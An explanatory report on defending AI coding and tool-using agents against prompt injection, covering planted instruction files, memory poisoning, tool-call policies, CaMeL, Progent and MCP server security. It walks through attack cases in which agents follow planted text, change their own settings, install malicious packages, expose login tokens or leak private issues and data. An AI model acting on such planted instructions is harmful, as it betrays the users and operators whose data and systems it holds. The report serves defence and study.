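In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) tested the first half of this path, from a bug report to the agent's action. They turned six reports from two real projects into 696 malicious variants and asked coding agents to fix the reported problems. The headline attack success rate was 79%, and AGENTS.md was among the targets. That rate may not hold for other projects because the variants came from only six reports, but the results show that a stranger's report is a practical route to a trusted file.

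### Planted files in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, the security firm Forever Security found an instruction file of this kind on a customer's computer. The firm's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes a coding agent that tried mid-session to install a known malicious software package. The instruction was in an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, disguised as engineering notes. Forever Security's monitoring software stopped the installation before any code ran.

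Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security showed that a website can save such a file without the user clicking anything, but David (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that there is no evidence an attacker used this route against the customer.

The firm then tested the attack. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports these results:

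- Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these used a harmless substitute, and the researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine.
- Claude Code exposed the user's login token in about 50% of attempts. For this test, the researchers wrote a different file themselves.

KIberblick adds that Claude Code ran the researchers' code within the same session in about a fifth of attempts. The two products' rates cannot be compared directly because the files and the harms differed, but the researchers did find Claude much harder to fool.

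In both cases, the agent first changed its own settings. Codex's settings apply to the whole computer, so the attacker's command would run again in every later session, in any project, even if the user deleted the planted file. Anyone holding the token could use the victim's account.

KIberblick had found no statement from OpenAI or Anthropic by October 27. Forever Security argues that the two companies have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. That is true of the loading step, but the design could change. According to Markovic, Codex follows such files only in folders it trusts, and Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. Instruction files that arrive later are then trusted too. If the harness instead required the user to approve each file's exact contents, and to approve them again after any change,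 a new file in Downloads would at least trigger an approval request.

The figures come from Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents. It also reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder. Its customers may not be typical, but even a much smaller share would make the folder a worthwhile target for attackers. Users can avoid this exposure by starting agents only in project folders whose contents they know.

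### How a bad memory spreads

Memory is harder to inspect than an instruction file because the agent adds entries during ordinary work, and nobody may read them. The bug-fixing agent can illustrate the four stages an entry passes through.

1. **Writing.** A stranger's bug report falsely mentions that the maintainers want related private issues quoted in public replies. The agent summarises the report and saves a note about this supposed preference.
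2. **Storage.** The note goes into the memory store with a date and perhaps a topic. If the harness does not record the source, nothing now connects the note with the stranger.
3. **Retrieval.** Weeks later, another user asks for help with a similar bug. The harness searches the store for entries with related words or meaning and adds the closest matches to the model's input.
4. **Use.** The model reads the note as something the agent learned earlier, and copies a private issue into a public comment.

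A filter on incoming reports would have found only a remark about how a team works, and one on the later session would find a note by the agent and a request from an honest user. The agent may also periodically summarise its notes, which copies the false claim into new entries that remain after the first note is deleted.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, trace the main steps in several years of research on attacks against agent memory. AgentPoison planted entries that the agent retrieved when a query contained a chosen trigger. MINJA showed that an attacker without access to the memory store could add harmful entries by sending the agent ordinary queries. MemoryGraft planted false records of past experience, which the agent used as a guide. Zombie Agents described the whole cycle, in which outside text enters memory through the normal update process and returns in another session as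 an instruction.

Ouyang and Hou also measured the effect on three recent models. In the first session, the agent summarised an outside company's document and saved the summary. In the second, it retrieved only the summary and decided what to do. With no defence, GPT-5.3-Codex made the unwanted tool call in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. GPT-5.2 never made it. Samples this small give only a rough idea of the rates, but they show that a summary can carry an attack into a later session without the original document.

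### Protecting stored text

The simplest protection for an instruction file is to stop the agent from changing it. An operator can make the file read-only for the agent's account and keep the master copy in version control, which records every change and who made it. Anyone changing the file then has to submit the edit for review, as with code. The sandbox has to enforce this limit and also block the agent from creating instruction files that do not exist yet. One version of Claude Code's Linux sandbox protected only existing configuration files, which left new projects unprotected.

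The Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after the AGENTS.md format, likewise assigns enforcement to sandboxes, automated checks in the build pipeline and rules on who may change the main branch of the code. In its view, the advantage of a shared format is that a team can correct a wrong instruction for all its agents by editing a single file. But a malicious change that gets past review also reaches all of them. A build that runs code from a compromised library can also alter the file.

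Reviewers need instruction files short enough to read closely. *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, presented at ICLR 2026, reports that such files did not improve coding agents' success rate and raised the cost of running the agents by more than 20%. These results are averages, so some files may help, but a team can probably cut a lot of text without harm. Reviewers should also use a tool that reveals invisible characters, because a model can read instructions written in them that a person would not see in an ordinary editor.

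Memory needs to accept new entries, so an operator cannot simply lock it. Other measures can limit how far a bad entry travels:

- **Separate stores.** If each user and each kind of task has its own memory, a false note from a public bug report cannot turn up when the agent prepares a release. The agent also loses lessons that would have been useful in both.
- **Review of writes.** A person or a set of rules approves entries before they take effect. This suits a small store of lasting preferences better than an agent that saves hundreds of notes a day. A false note about the maintainers' wishes may look entirely reasonable to a reviewer who does not know where it came from.
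- **Expiry.** Entries disappear after a set time unless someone renews them. A summary must keep the expiry date of its oldest source, or else an agent that keeps rewriting its notes will keep a bad one alive.
- **Rollback.** Regular copies of the store let an operator return to a state from before the attack, at the price of losing every good entry made since. To choose the right copy, the operator has to know when the bad entry arrived.

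None of the experiments described so far tested these four measures, so the case for them is based on how entries spread. All four work better if each entry has a record of its origin. Reviewers can then see that a claim came from a stranger, and an operator can find every note derived from a bad one.

### MemLineage

Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage is a system for keeping such records and acting on them. The agent can still recall a note based on outside text, but the note cannot justify a sensitive action such as sending money or running code. The system has six parts, which handle an entry in this order:

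1. It attaches a record to each new entry, with the writer, a fingerprint of the source data and a list of parents, meaning the earlier entries that the model had in its input when it wrote this one.
2. The writer signs the entry with a private key, so nobody else can forge or alter it unnoticed.
3. A log that only allows additions stores a fingerprint of the entry. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log and leaves the old record in place.
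4. The system calculates a trust label for the entry from the labels of its parents.
5. At retrieval, it checks the signature and the log, drops any entry that fails, and shows the label with the rest.
6. Before a sensitive tool call, a gate outside the model checks which entries the call depends on, and refuses it if one of them descends from an untrusted source.

Steps 2 and 3 catch an outsider who inserts an entry directly. They do not catch the false note about the maintainers, because the agent really did write and sign it. That case depends on step 4, which uses the following rule:

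trust(c) = max over p ∈ P꜀ of 1[w(p,c) > τ] · trust(p)

Here c is the new entry and P꜀ is the set of its parents. Trust labels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). The weight w(p,c), between 0 and 1, estimates how much parent p influenced the new entry. The bracketed term is 1 if the weight exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The entry therefore receives the least trusted label among the parents whose weight exceeds τ.

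Suppose the threshold τ is 0.3 and the stranger's bug report has label 3. If the report influenced the agent's note with a weight of 0.8, the note also gets label 3, even though it has the agent's valid signature. A later summary of the note gets label 3 too if the note influenced it with a weight above 0.3. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label persists through any number of steps, provided that every weight exceeds the threshold.

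The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the weights are. The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1. It never loses a label, but it marks a harmless note as untrusted just because outside text was present when the agent wrote it. A second method asks another language model to estimate the influence. It marks fewer entries by mistake, but a label can be lost when a weight falls below the threshold τ. If the first weight is 0.9 and each later one is 30% smaller than the one before, the fifth is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With τ at 0.3, the fifth summary would lose its label. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.1 for chains of that length. A third method reads the influence from the model's internal attention values, which requires access to the model's parameters.

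When no parent scores above the threshold, the system labels the entry as trusted. Ouyang and Hou call this default conservative, but it is risky for security because an attacker who gets the judging model to give low scores can remove the warning. They acknowledge the risk and let operators reverse the default, which produces more false alarms.

They first tested the design with scripted attacks, using the simplest weighting method and no live model:

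| Scripted attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider inserts entries with a hidden trigger | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Poisoned experience enters under the agent's own name | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| The agent turns outside text into a harmful note | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

Like Uppala's zero for removed tools, the results in the last column follow from the design and mainly confirm that the code works. The trials with live models are closer to real use. In the two-session test, MemLineage reduced unwanted calls from 25% to 0% in 20 trials with GPT-5.3-Codex, and from 20% to 0% in 10 trials with GPT-5.4 mini. The 95% confidence intervals still include true rates of up to 16% and 28%, respectively.

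Another test used six banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in one task and the agent completed the user's task in two. With MemLineage, no attack succeeded and the agent completed four tasks. It completed five when the gate could repair a payment by replacing the attacker's account number with one from a trusted bill. When the researchers deliberately made the agent credulous, the attack succeeded in all six tasks without a defence and in none with MemLineage.

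In these banking tests, however, the information about which bills to trust came from the benchmark's own answer data. A company would have to supply that information itself, for example from its bank's records or an approved list of payees. An agent that works mainly with emails and bug reports may have no such source for most of the information it needs.

Signing, logging and checking an entry takes less than a millisecond, far less than a model call, although the second weighting method adds one model call for each entry written. Refusals can add more computing time. When the gate removed the untrusted text and asked the agent to try again, the agent often repeated the forbidden request, and the gate refused an average of about five calls per task.

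Simpler defences can also block these attacks. In a scripted version of the two-session test, withholding the stored summary stopped the harmful call, and so did treating everything in the model's input as tainted once any outside text was present. MemLineage's advantage is that the agent can keep using its memory for harmless work, so an operator whose agent rarely needs old notes may do just as well with a fresh memory for each task. Fides, an earlier system, attaches trust labels while the agent plans its actions, but according to Ouyang and Hou it does not preserve those labels when the agent writes a new memory.

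MemLineage assumes that the attacker cannot alter the harness, steal a signing key or tamper with the model. Its main scripted tests used fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues showed that such tests can greatly overstate how well a defence works when it depends on a model's judgment. The version with equal weights is less vulnerable to this problem because no wording can change a weight of 1. Neither version is meant to stop an injection that does harm within a single session, before anything reaches memory.

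## Limiting which tools an agent may call

An injection that does its harm within a single session never passes through memory, but it still has to cause a tool call. A tool call consists of a tool's name and arguments in a fixed format, which ordinary code can check far more reliably than any filter can judge the meaning of an email.

### From proposal to execution

Many systems place a gateway, a program that relays requests, between the agent and its tools. A call then runs through these steps:

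1. The harness asks which tools are available and adds their descriptions to the model's input.
2. The model proposes a call, such as "post a comment" with an issue number and a text.
3. The gateway compares the call with written rules and allows or refuses it.
4. If the rules allow the call, the tool carries it out.
5. The result returns through the gateway, which can remove parts of it before the model reads them.

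A rule can apply as early as step 1. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes an AWS gateway that identifies which tools the rules would block whatever the arguments and leaves them off the list. Uppala's proxy removed tools in much the same way.

At step 3, a rule can also limit the arguments of a tool call. In an example from AWS, an agent may apply a bulk discount only for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, and never to limited-edition or seasonal goods. The customer's tier comes from a signed login token that the model cannot alter. The model supplies the quantity, so the rule can check that it is at least 50 but not that it matches what the customer asked for. If the customer asked for 60 items and the model enters 600, the quantity still passes the check.

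Some rules depend on what the agent has already done. Posting a public comment is harmless at the start of a run and risky after the agent has read a private issue, although the two calls may look identical.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) extends least privilege to the data that a tool returns and the authority that an agent hands to a sub-agent. For returned data, according to Help Net Security, AWS staff advise in the guide they wrote with the SANS Institute that an agent should not be able to fetch a record that its user cannot open in the normal application. The company's existing access system should apply this limit when the agent queries the data, so that forbidden records never reach the model and a confused deputy has no extra read authority.

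Developers often have to add these checks themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they let a developer choose which tools exist but do not authorise each call by default. If a developer gives the bug-fixing agent a comment tool in such a framework, the agent can by default comment on every issue its token can reach.

### Default-deny and policy engines

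Under default-deny, the gateway refuses every call that no rule permits. If whoever writes the rules forgets a tool, legitimate calls to it fail and someone complains. If the gateway instead blocks only the calls on a list, a forgotten tool stays open, perhaps without anyone noticing. According to Help Net Security, the AWS and SANS guide calls default-deny at the tool call the most critical design pattern for agent security and names Cedar and Open Policy Agent as ways to run it at scale.

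Open Policy Agent is an open-source policy engine. Cedar, which AWS developed and released as open source, is a language for writing the rules that a policy engine applies. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action under stated conditions. A rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it, whatever their order. Because Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests, software can analyse a whole set of rules mathematically.

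This analysis can find mistakes that people easily miss. In another AWS example, a discount rule excludes limited-edition goods. An editor adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders above 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition makes the rule look stricter. Cedar's analysis tool reports that the new rule is more permissive than the old one.

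AWS has a commercial interest in Cedar, but NVIDIA is also adopting the language for its OpenShell sandbox. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) lists the ability to compare policies as one of the reasons.

Writing the rules still takes a lot of work. AWS Greenlight, a service released in preview in December 2026, uses a language model to draft them from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that the service flags conflicting rules and shows which recorded calls a proposed change would have blocked. This is useful because the main everyday drawback of default-deny is that it refuses legitimate calls. Mathematical checks can only show whether the rules are consistent and what they allow, so a person still has to decide whether the rules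 match what the company wants.

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so it cannot express rules about a sequence of requests. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives examples of such rules, including one that keeps a running total of payments and one that bars an agent from contacting outsiders after it has accessed confidential data.

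Such rules are easy to get subtly wrong. Suppose an agent may transfer at most $5,000 and requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third. Dogwood also needs a complete and trustworthy record of the agent's actions, and Cedar's analysis tools do not work on Dogwood's rules about sequences. InfoQ noted that AWS meant Dogwood's first interpreter for testing rather than production, although AWS's own policy service already supported the language. AWS has since released a local engine for Dogwood and a sandbox that uses it.

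### A policy for the bug-fixing agent

A short policy for the bug-fixing agent might read as follows. The gateway refuses any call that rules 1 to 4 do not permit.

1. The agent may read any issue in this project's tracker.
2. It may comment on the public issue that started the run, and on no other.
3. It may edit files on a new branch (a separate copy of the code), except for instruction files and pipeline settings.
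4. It may start a test build of that branch.
5. Once it has requested a private issue, it may not make any call whose result outsiders can see.

Suppose public issue 812 starts a run. The agent reads the report and two similar public issues, fixes the fault on a branch, and proposes a comment on issue 812 saying that a fix is ready. Rule 2 permits the comment because the issue number matches. Rule 5 does not apply because the agent has not requested a private issue. The gateway therefore passes the call on.

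In another run, the report in issue 815 contains an instruction to quote a related private issue in the reply. The agent follows the instruction and requests the private issue, which rule 1 permits. It then proposes a comment on issue 815 containing the private text. Rule 2 permits this comment, but rule 5 forbids it, and the prohibition takes precedence. The result would be the same however the attacker worded the report.

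Rule 5 also blocks legitimate work. An agent that reads a private issue for a good reason can no longer answer the public report, so a maintainer has to do it. If the company publishes its branches and build logs, the agent cannot save its fix or run a build either. Because the rule depends on the agent's earlier actions, Cedar can express it only if another program records those actions and supplies the record with each request.

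### Private data, untrusted content and outward communication

The leak from issue 815 requires a single agent to have access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" builds on this idea by limiting an agent to at most two of three similar capabilities in a session unless a person supervises it. One of Meta's three is the ability to change things or communicate, so the rule covers sabotage as well as leaks. AWS's *Agentic security* likewise advises against letting any single component combine all three.

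For the bug-fixing agent, each choice has a different price:

| Capability given up | What changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The agent works only from reports that a maintainer has checked and rewritten | Maintainers do much of the work the agent was meant to save |
| Private data | The agent cannot open private issues | It may miss that a crash is a known fault, or repeat work already under way |
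| Outward communication | Comments and code changes wait until a maintainer publishes them | Every reply is delayed, and someone has to read each one closely |

The company would probably do best to give up the agent's access to private data. The agent exists to handle public reports, and it can answer most of them without private issues. Rule 1 can then be limited to public issues, and rule 5 becomes unnecessary. Losing this access matters most for security bugs, which projects often discuss in private until a fix is ready. A maintainer would have to recognise those reports and handle them separately. The agent could still damage the code, so the limits in rules 2 to 4 have to stay.

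GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* applies the trifecta to the company's own coding agents, but describes the third element as acting without human approval. According to GitLab, agents that run in its sandboxed build jobs don't have all three elements. Agents in the chat window or a developer's editor have all three unless someone restricts their tools, and their security depends mainly on people approving actions.

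GitLab also suggests splitting a code-review agent into two agents, a reader and a writer. The reader studies the proposed change and writes a summary, which the writer turns into a public comment without seeing the original. GitLab accepts that an injection may spoil the analysis but says that it cannot spread. This is too optimistic, because Ouyang and Hou's experiments showed that a summary can carry an instruction from one session to the next. If the reader has access to secrets, it might also copy one into the summary, and the writer would publish it. The split works much better if the reader has no access to private data.

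### CaMeL

CaMeL, a research design from 2025, makes the separation stricter by having one model plan the task and another read the untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the content that tools return.
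2. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores their results as variables.
3. If the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, the interpreter asks a quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. Each variable has a label that records where its value came from and who may read it.
5. Before a tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against security policies.

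Suppose a user asks CaMeL to send Ana a summary of Tuesday's meeting notes. CaMeL's program finds the notes, summarises them and sends the result. A sentence hidden in the notes can distort the summary, but it cannot add a second email, because the program has no such step. But if the program takes Ana's address from the notes, the hidden sentence might change it. A policy can then block the program from sending private data to an address from an untrusted source.

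On AgentDojo, the benchmark for prompt injection, CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching or filtering the list of tools, and lost a comparatively modest amount of usefulness, according to Peters-Gill and colleagues. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tried a different kind of attack, which plants false data instead of instructions:

| Version of CaMeL | Attack success |
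|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% |
| Separate models, no policies | 25.0% |
| Labels and policies | 23.1% |
| Labels and policies, strict tracking | 0% |

Strict tracking also follows indirect influence, as when an untrusted value decides which branch of the program runs. The zero result is encouraging, but it depends on precise policies for every sensitive tool, and the same paper warns that complete policies are much harder to define in real settings. Without complete policies, an attacker still cannot change the plan but can often corrupt the values in it.

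CaMeL suits tasks whose steps the planner can foresee. The steps of a bug fix are rarely foreseeable, because the right file to edit depends on the report, the code and the test results. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kaer* that a plan broad enough to cover every possible turn restricts little. Their system starts with a minimal plan and revises it only when a step fails. The agent whose step failed picks the reason from a fixed list, so it cannot pass instructions to the planner in free text. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks, compared with 35.0% for an undefended system and 69.8% for ControlValve, an earlier defence. Kaer completed 64.3% of harmless tasks, ten percentage points more than ControlValve. The attacks and tasks came from a benchmark that Mallick and colleagues built themselves.

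CaMeL's guarantee also covers only one agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, one that read a database and one that sent messages. They planted an instruction in the database and asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of the job applicants. The coordinator and the database agent treated the text as untrusted, as designed. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treats any request as trusted. The messaging agent sent the applicants' data to an outside address as well as to the colleague.

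Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last gain is small, but the leak of the applicants' data shows why an operator should not rely on the 0.2%. Multi-CaMeL completes fewer tasks, although the loss is modest for the strongest models. CaMeLoT instead extends CaMeL with rules about the order of events, which software can check before a plan runs.

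### Progent and MiniScope

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent plan as it goes but restricts its tool calls. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy for that task alone. The policy lists the permitted tools and the conditions on their arguments, and ordinary code checks every call against it. The language model can propose changes to the policy as the agent gathers more information.

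Outside text can influence those proposals, so a second program compares each new policy with the current one. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A proposed policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that every call P′ allows, P allows too. Any other change is an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, looks for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If no such call exists, Progent applies the change at once. Otherwise the change needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same.

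The bug-fixing agent's first policy might allow it only to read issue 812 and edit the code. After reading the issue, the agent may need to run a build, which requires expanding the policy. If it then finds that the fault is in one file, a rule that limits editing to that file narrows the policy and takes effect automatically.

With GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks on both benchmarks as it did without Progent. The first policy, without updates, cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

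In the main tests, Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The rates were therefore low because GPT-4o wrote good policies, not because of the guarantee about expansions. An attacker who targets the policy-writing model might do better, as Nasr and colleagues did against other defences that depend on a model. An approver who reads the requests would make that harder, and only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

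*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's result may loosen the policy, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. The solver addresses the objection about loosening, provided that someone reviews the expansions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents *CapScope*, a more recent design for coding agents that avoids such loosening by setting a limit on authority before the agent reads anything from the repository. A model predicts what authority the task will need, ordinary code turns the prediction into the limit, and sub-agents can only receive authority within it. However, a wrong prediction can stop the agent halfway through a legitimate fix.

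MiniScope works with the permissions that online services already offer. Many services use OAuth, a standard for granting a program limited access to an account, and divide that access into scopes such as "read issues" and the broader "read and write issues", which contains it. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope orders scopes by what they contain, then solves an integer program, a calculation over yes-or-no choices, to find the set with the lowest penalty for the task under a model that assigns penalties to sets of scopes.

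The set of permissions MiniScope selects may not be the only reasonable one, and *Incomparable Minima* criticises MiniScope for not discussing whether its solution is unique. Suppose one scope allows reading and commenting in a single project, and another allows only reading, but in every project. Neither contains the other, so there is no single "least" privilege. The result depends on how the designer weights each kind of access, which means deciding whether it is worse for an agent to read too widely or to write where it doesn't need to.

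*CreepScope* (2026) raises the separate problem that an agent may keep permissions it has finished using. The agent's total access can then keep growing even if each call is properly authorised. An operator therefore needs to withdraw permissions as well as grant them carefully.

These designs are hard to compare because, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the field has no agreed way to evaluate them. The paper's proposed measures include the share of attacks prevented, wrongly refused calls, delay and the burden on users. That burden matters because people may soon switch off a system that asks for approval fifty times a day, even if it blocks every attack.

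### When to ask a person

Human approval can catch a harmful call that every rule permits, but only if the person looks at the request. AWS warns that relying on approval as the main control can lead to approval fatigue, in which people accept requests out of habit. It gives no measurements, and there is little direct evidence for agents. Christodorescu and colleagues list human weakness as a factor in two of their eleven case studies of real attacks, one of them against OpenAI's browser agent Operator. These cases are illustrations and don't measure how often approval fails.

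The main argument for asking users for approval only rarely is that when very few requests are malicious, people can get into the habit of approving everything. Suppose a team's agents send a developer 200 requests each working day, and one request a month is malicious. Over 20 working days, that is one in 4,000. A developer who always clicks "approve" is right 3,999 times and saves hours, and the ordinary requests do nothing to correct the habit. Editor-based coding agents come close to this situation. In GitLab's, the user must approve every terminal command and every call that writes to GitLab, and a single bug fix can involve dozens of commands.

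Requiring a person's approval makes more sense for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a release, deleting data, paying money or sending private information outside the company. An edit on a branch does not need separate approval if a maintainer will review the branch anyway. According to Help Net Security, the AWS and SANS guide recommends sending high-impact actions to a person however confident the system is, and letting low-impact ones run unattended when confidence is high. AWS similarly describes a mature system as one where high-risk changes wait for a person and a default-deny policy checks every call.

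An approval request should show the exact recipient, amount or text. A summary by the agent is less useful because a prompt injection may have influenced it. The approval should apply only to those arguments, so that the agent cannot get approval for one message and send another.

### Misuse within permissions

Neither rules nor tailored permissions prevent an agent from misusing an allowed tool. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that exploit this gap from Progent's scope, such as persuading a shopping agent to favour one product among several valid choices. They also exclude attacks on the text an agent writes. Mallick and colleagues exclude cases where an agent deletes data it may legitimately access. The bug-fixing agent could introduce a security flaw into a file it is allowed to edit, which a code review might catch but a rule about file names would not.

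Rules also depend on tools with clear meanings, which agents that work through clicks and keystrokes lack. Christodorescu and colleagues note that CaMeL has the same requirement. ceLLMate avoids the problem for browser agents by checking web requests, but it needs website developers to supply information about what the requests do. An agent that operates ordinary desktop programs may not make any web requests to check. How to derive the right rules automatically from a user's task is still an open question.

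Coding agents have this problem with the command line, a single tool that can run any program. CapScope's command checker recognises familiar programs that only read or search files, but such a list cannot cover everything a developer might run. GitLab points out that an agent that only reviews code doesn't need the command line. The bug-fixing agent has to run tests, so its developer could replace the command line with a tool that runs only the project's test suite. But letting the agent run tests also lets it run any code they contain.

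## MCP servers and other third-party tools

Like a test suite, almost any outside tool can run code that the agent's developer never saw. Many agents now reach such tools through MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software development kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

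### Hosts, clients and servers

In MCP, the host is the application that runs the agent, such as a coding assistant. The client is the part of the host that connects to servers. A server is a separate program that offers tools and often passes calls on to another service, such as an issue tracker. When the client requests the list of available tools, the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, as Padilla explains in *Exposed by Design* (2026). The schema sets the format of the tool's arguments.

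The model needs a tool's description because a name like "search" does not show whether the tool searches code, issues or the web. A good description may also specify when to use the tool, for example before proposing a fix. That is an instruction, so a filter that rejected every description containing instructions would reject good ones too. The model receives the descriptions before it makes any call, so a server can influence an agent that never uses the server's tools.

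A local server runs on the user's machine. The host starts it, and it normally has the user's access to files and environment variables (settings that often include passwords and keys). A remote server runs elsewhere and cannot read those files directly, but its operator can change it at any time, and anyone on the internet may be able to connect to it.

### How MCP servers have failed

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a May 2026 information sheet from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes several failures. In one, the security firm Invariant Labs connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions got the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages without notifying the user or getting approval. The agent was a confused deputy because the malicious server, which had no access to WhatsApp, exploited the agent's access.

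The malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use. A user who read the description before approving the server would have found nothing wrong. Security researchers call this a rug pull.

Two tools can also have the same name. Some agent frameworks look up a tool by name in public registries or local folders, and many clients can't specify which server's tool to use. A call intended for a company's own tool can then run an attacker's code. The NSA bases this warning on security research rather than a known attack. A host could avoid the problem by identifying each tool by both its server and its name.

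Invariant Labs also showed that overly broad account access can expose private data. Users of the GitHub MCP server gave it blanket permission to act for them in both private and public repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could then copy private content into a public repository, and the bug-fixing agent could leak private issues in the same way.

Other failures are ordinary software flaws that do not depend on deceiving a model:

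- MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers during development, accepted unverified input that let attackers run code remotely. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw, known as CVE-2025-49596.
- A flaw in OpenCode, a coding agent, could let a malicious server run code when a developer started to sign in to it, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026). The developers have since patched it.
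- The German web host Mittwald offered a server through which customers' AI assistants could manage their accounts. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, recounts that an attacker used a flaw in it to read customers' session tokens and compromised 56 customer projects.

Some servers are malicious from the start. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. On Windows, they launched malware that stole data and hijacked the clipboard. The malware started before the agent made its first tool call, so a policy engine that checks tool calls would not have stopped it from launching.

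### Authorization rules since 2024

The MCP specification originally left it to developers to decide who could use a server. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, traces the changes since then, most of which build on OAuth:

| Version | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None; the specification has no authorization framework |
| March 2025 | Adds a framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
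| June 2025 | Treats servers as OAuth resource servers, which accept tokens from a separate login service, and requires clients to state which server a token is for |
| November 2025 | Recommends a new way for clients to identify themselves to login services |
| July 2026 | Requires clients to check which login service sent a response, when the response names one, and deprecates the older way of registering clients |

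The June 2025 rule limits what a malicious server can do with a token. Suppose the bug-fixing agent uses one server for the tracker and another for documentation. If the documentation server's operator sends the agent's documentation token to the tracker server, the tracker server must reject it because the login service issued it for the documentation server.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, describe OAuth as mandatory for remote servers since March 2025. In fact, authorization has been optional in every version. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the current rules from the project that maintains the standard, only recommends that remote servers which do offer authorization follow the OAuth framework. Servers and clients that follow it have these duties:

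- A server must check that each token is valid and meant for that server. It must not accept tokens meant for other services or pass them on.
- A client must name the intended server when it requests a token, and must send the server only tokens from that server's own login service.
- A client should request only the permissions it needs, and can ask for more when a server refuses a call. This is a recommendation, not a requirement.

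The framework does not cover most local servers, which should take their credentials from the environment instead.

These rules cover who may connect and with which token. According to MCP's documentation, the protocol cannot enforce its wider security principles, such as user consent. A valid token does not show that a tool works as described or that its output is free of planted instructions. The March 2025 version also added labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but the server supplies them, so a malicious server can label a destructive tool as read-only. The authorization rules would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because the agent had legitimate connections to both servers.

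### The NSA's criticisms

The NSA's main complaint is that people adopted MCP faster than its designers developed its security, which left too many decisions to individual developers. The sheet examines the November 2025 version. The changelog for July 2026, from Model Context Protocol (2026), shows how far the next version answered its criticisms:

| NSA criticism | July 2026 version | Answered? |
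|---|---|---|
| Access control is optional, and components cannot exchange role-based permissions | No change | No |
| An attacker who takes over a session can impersonate the client | Removes protocol-level sessions and their identifiers, but keeps access tokens, which an attacker can still steal | Partly |
| Nothing requires tokens to expire or rotate | Adds no such requirement | No |
| Servers can send requests to clients, which reverses the usual direction | Lets servers ask for more input only in reply to a client's request | Largely |
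| A trusted server can change its tools without fresh approval | Clients can subscribe to notices of changes, but need not ask the user again | No |
| Developers decide what to log | Deprecates MCP's own logging feature and documents how to trace a request across systems | No |
| The protocol cannot check the integrity of messages | Adds no signatures | No |

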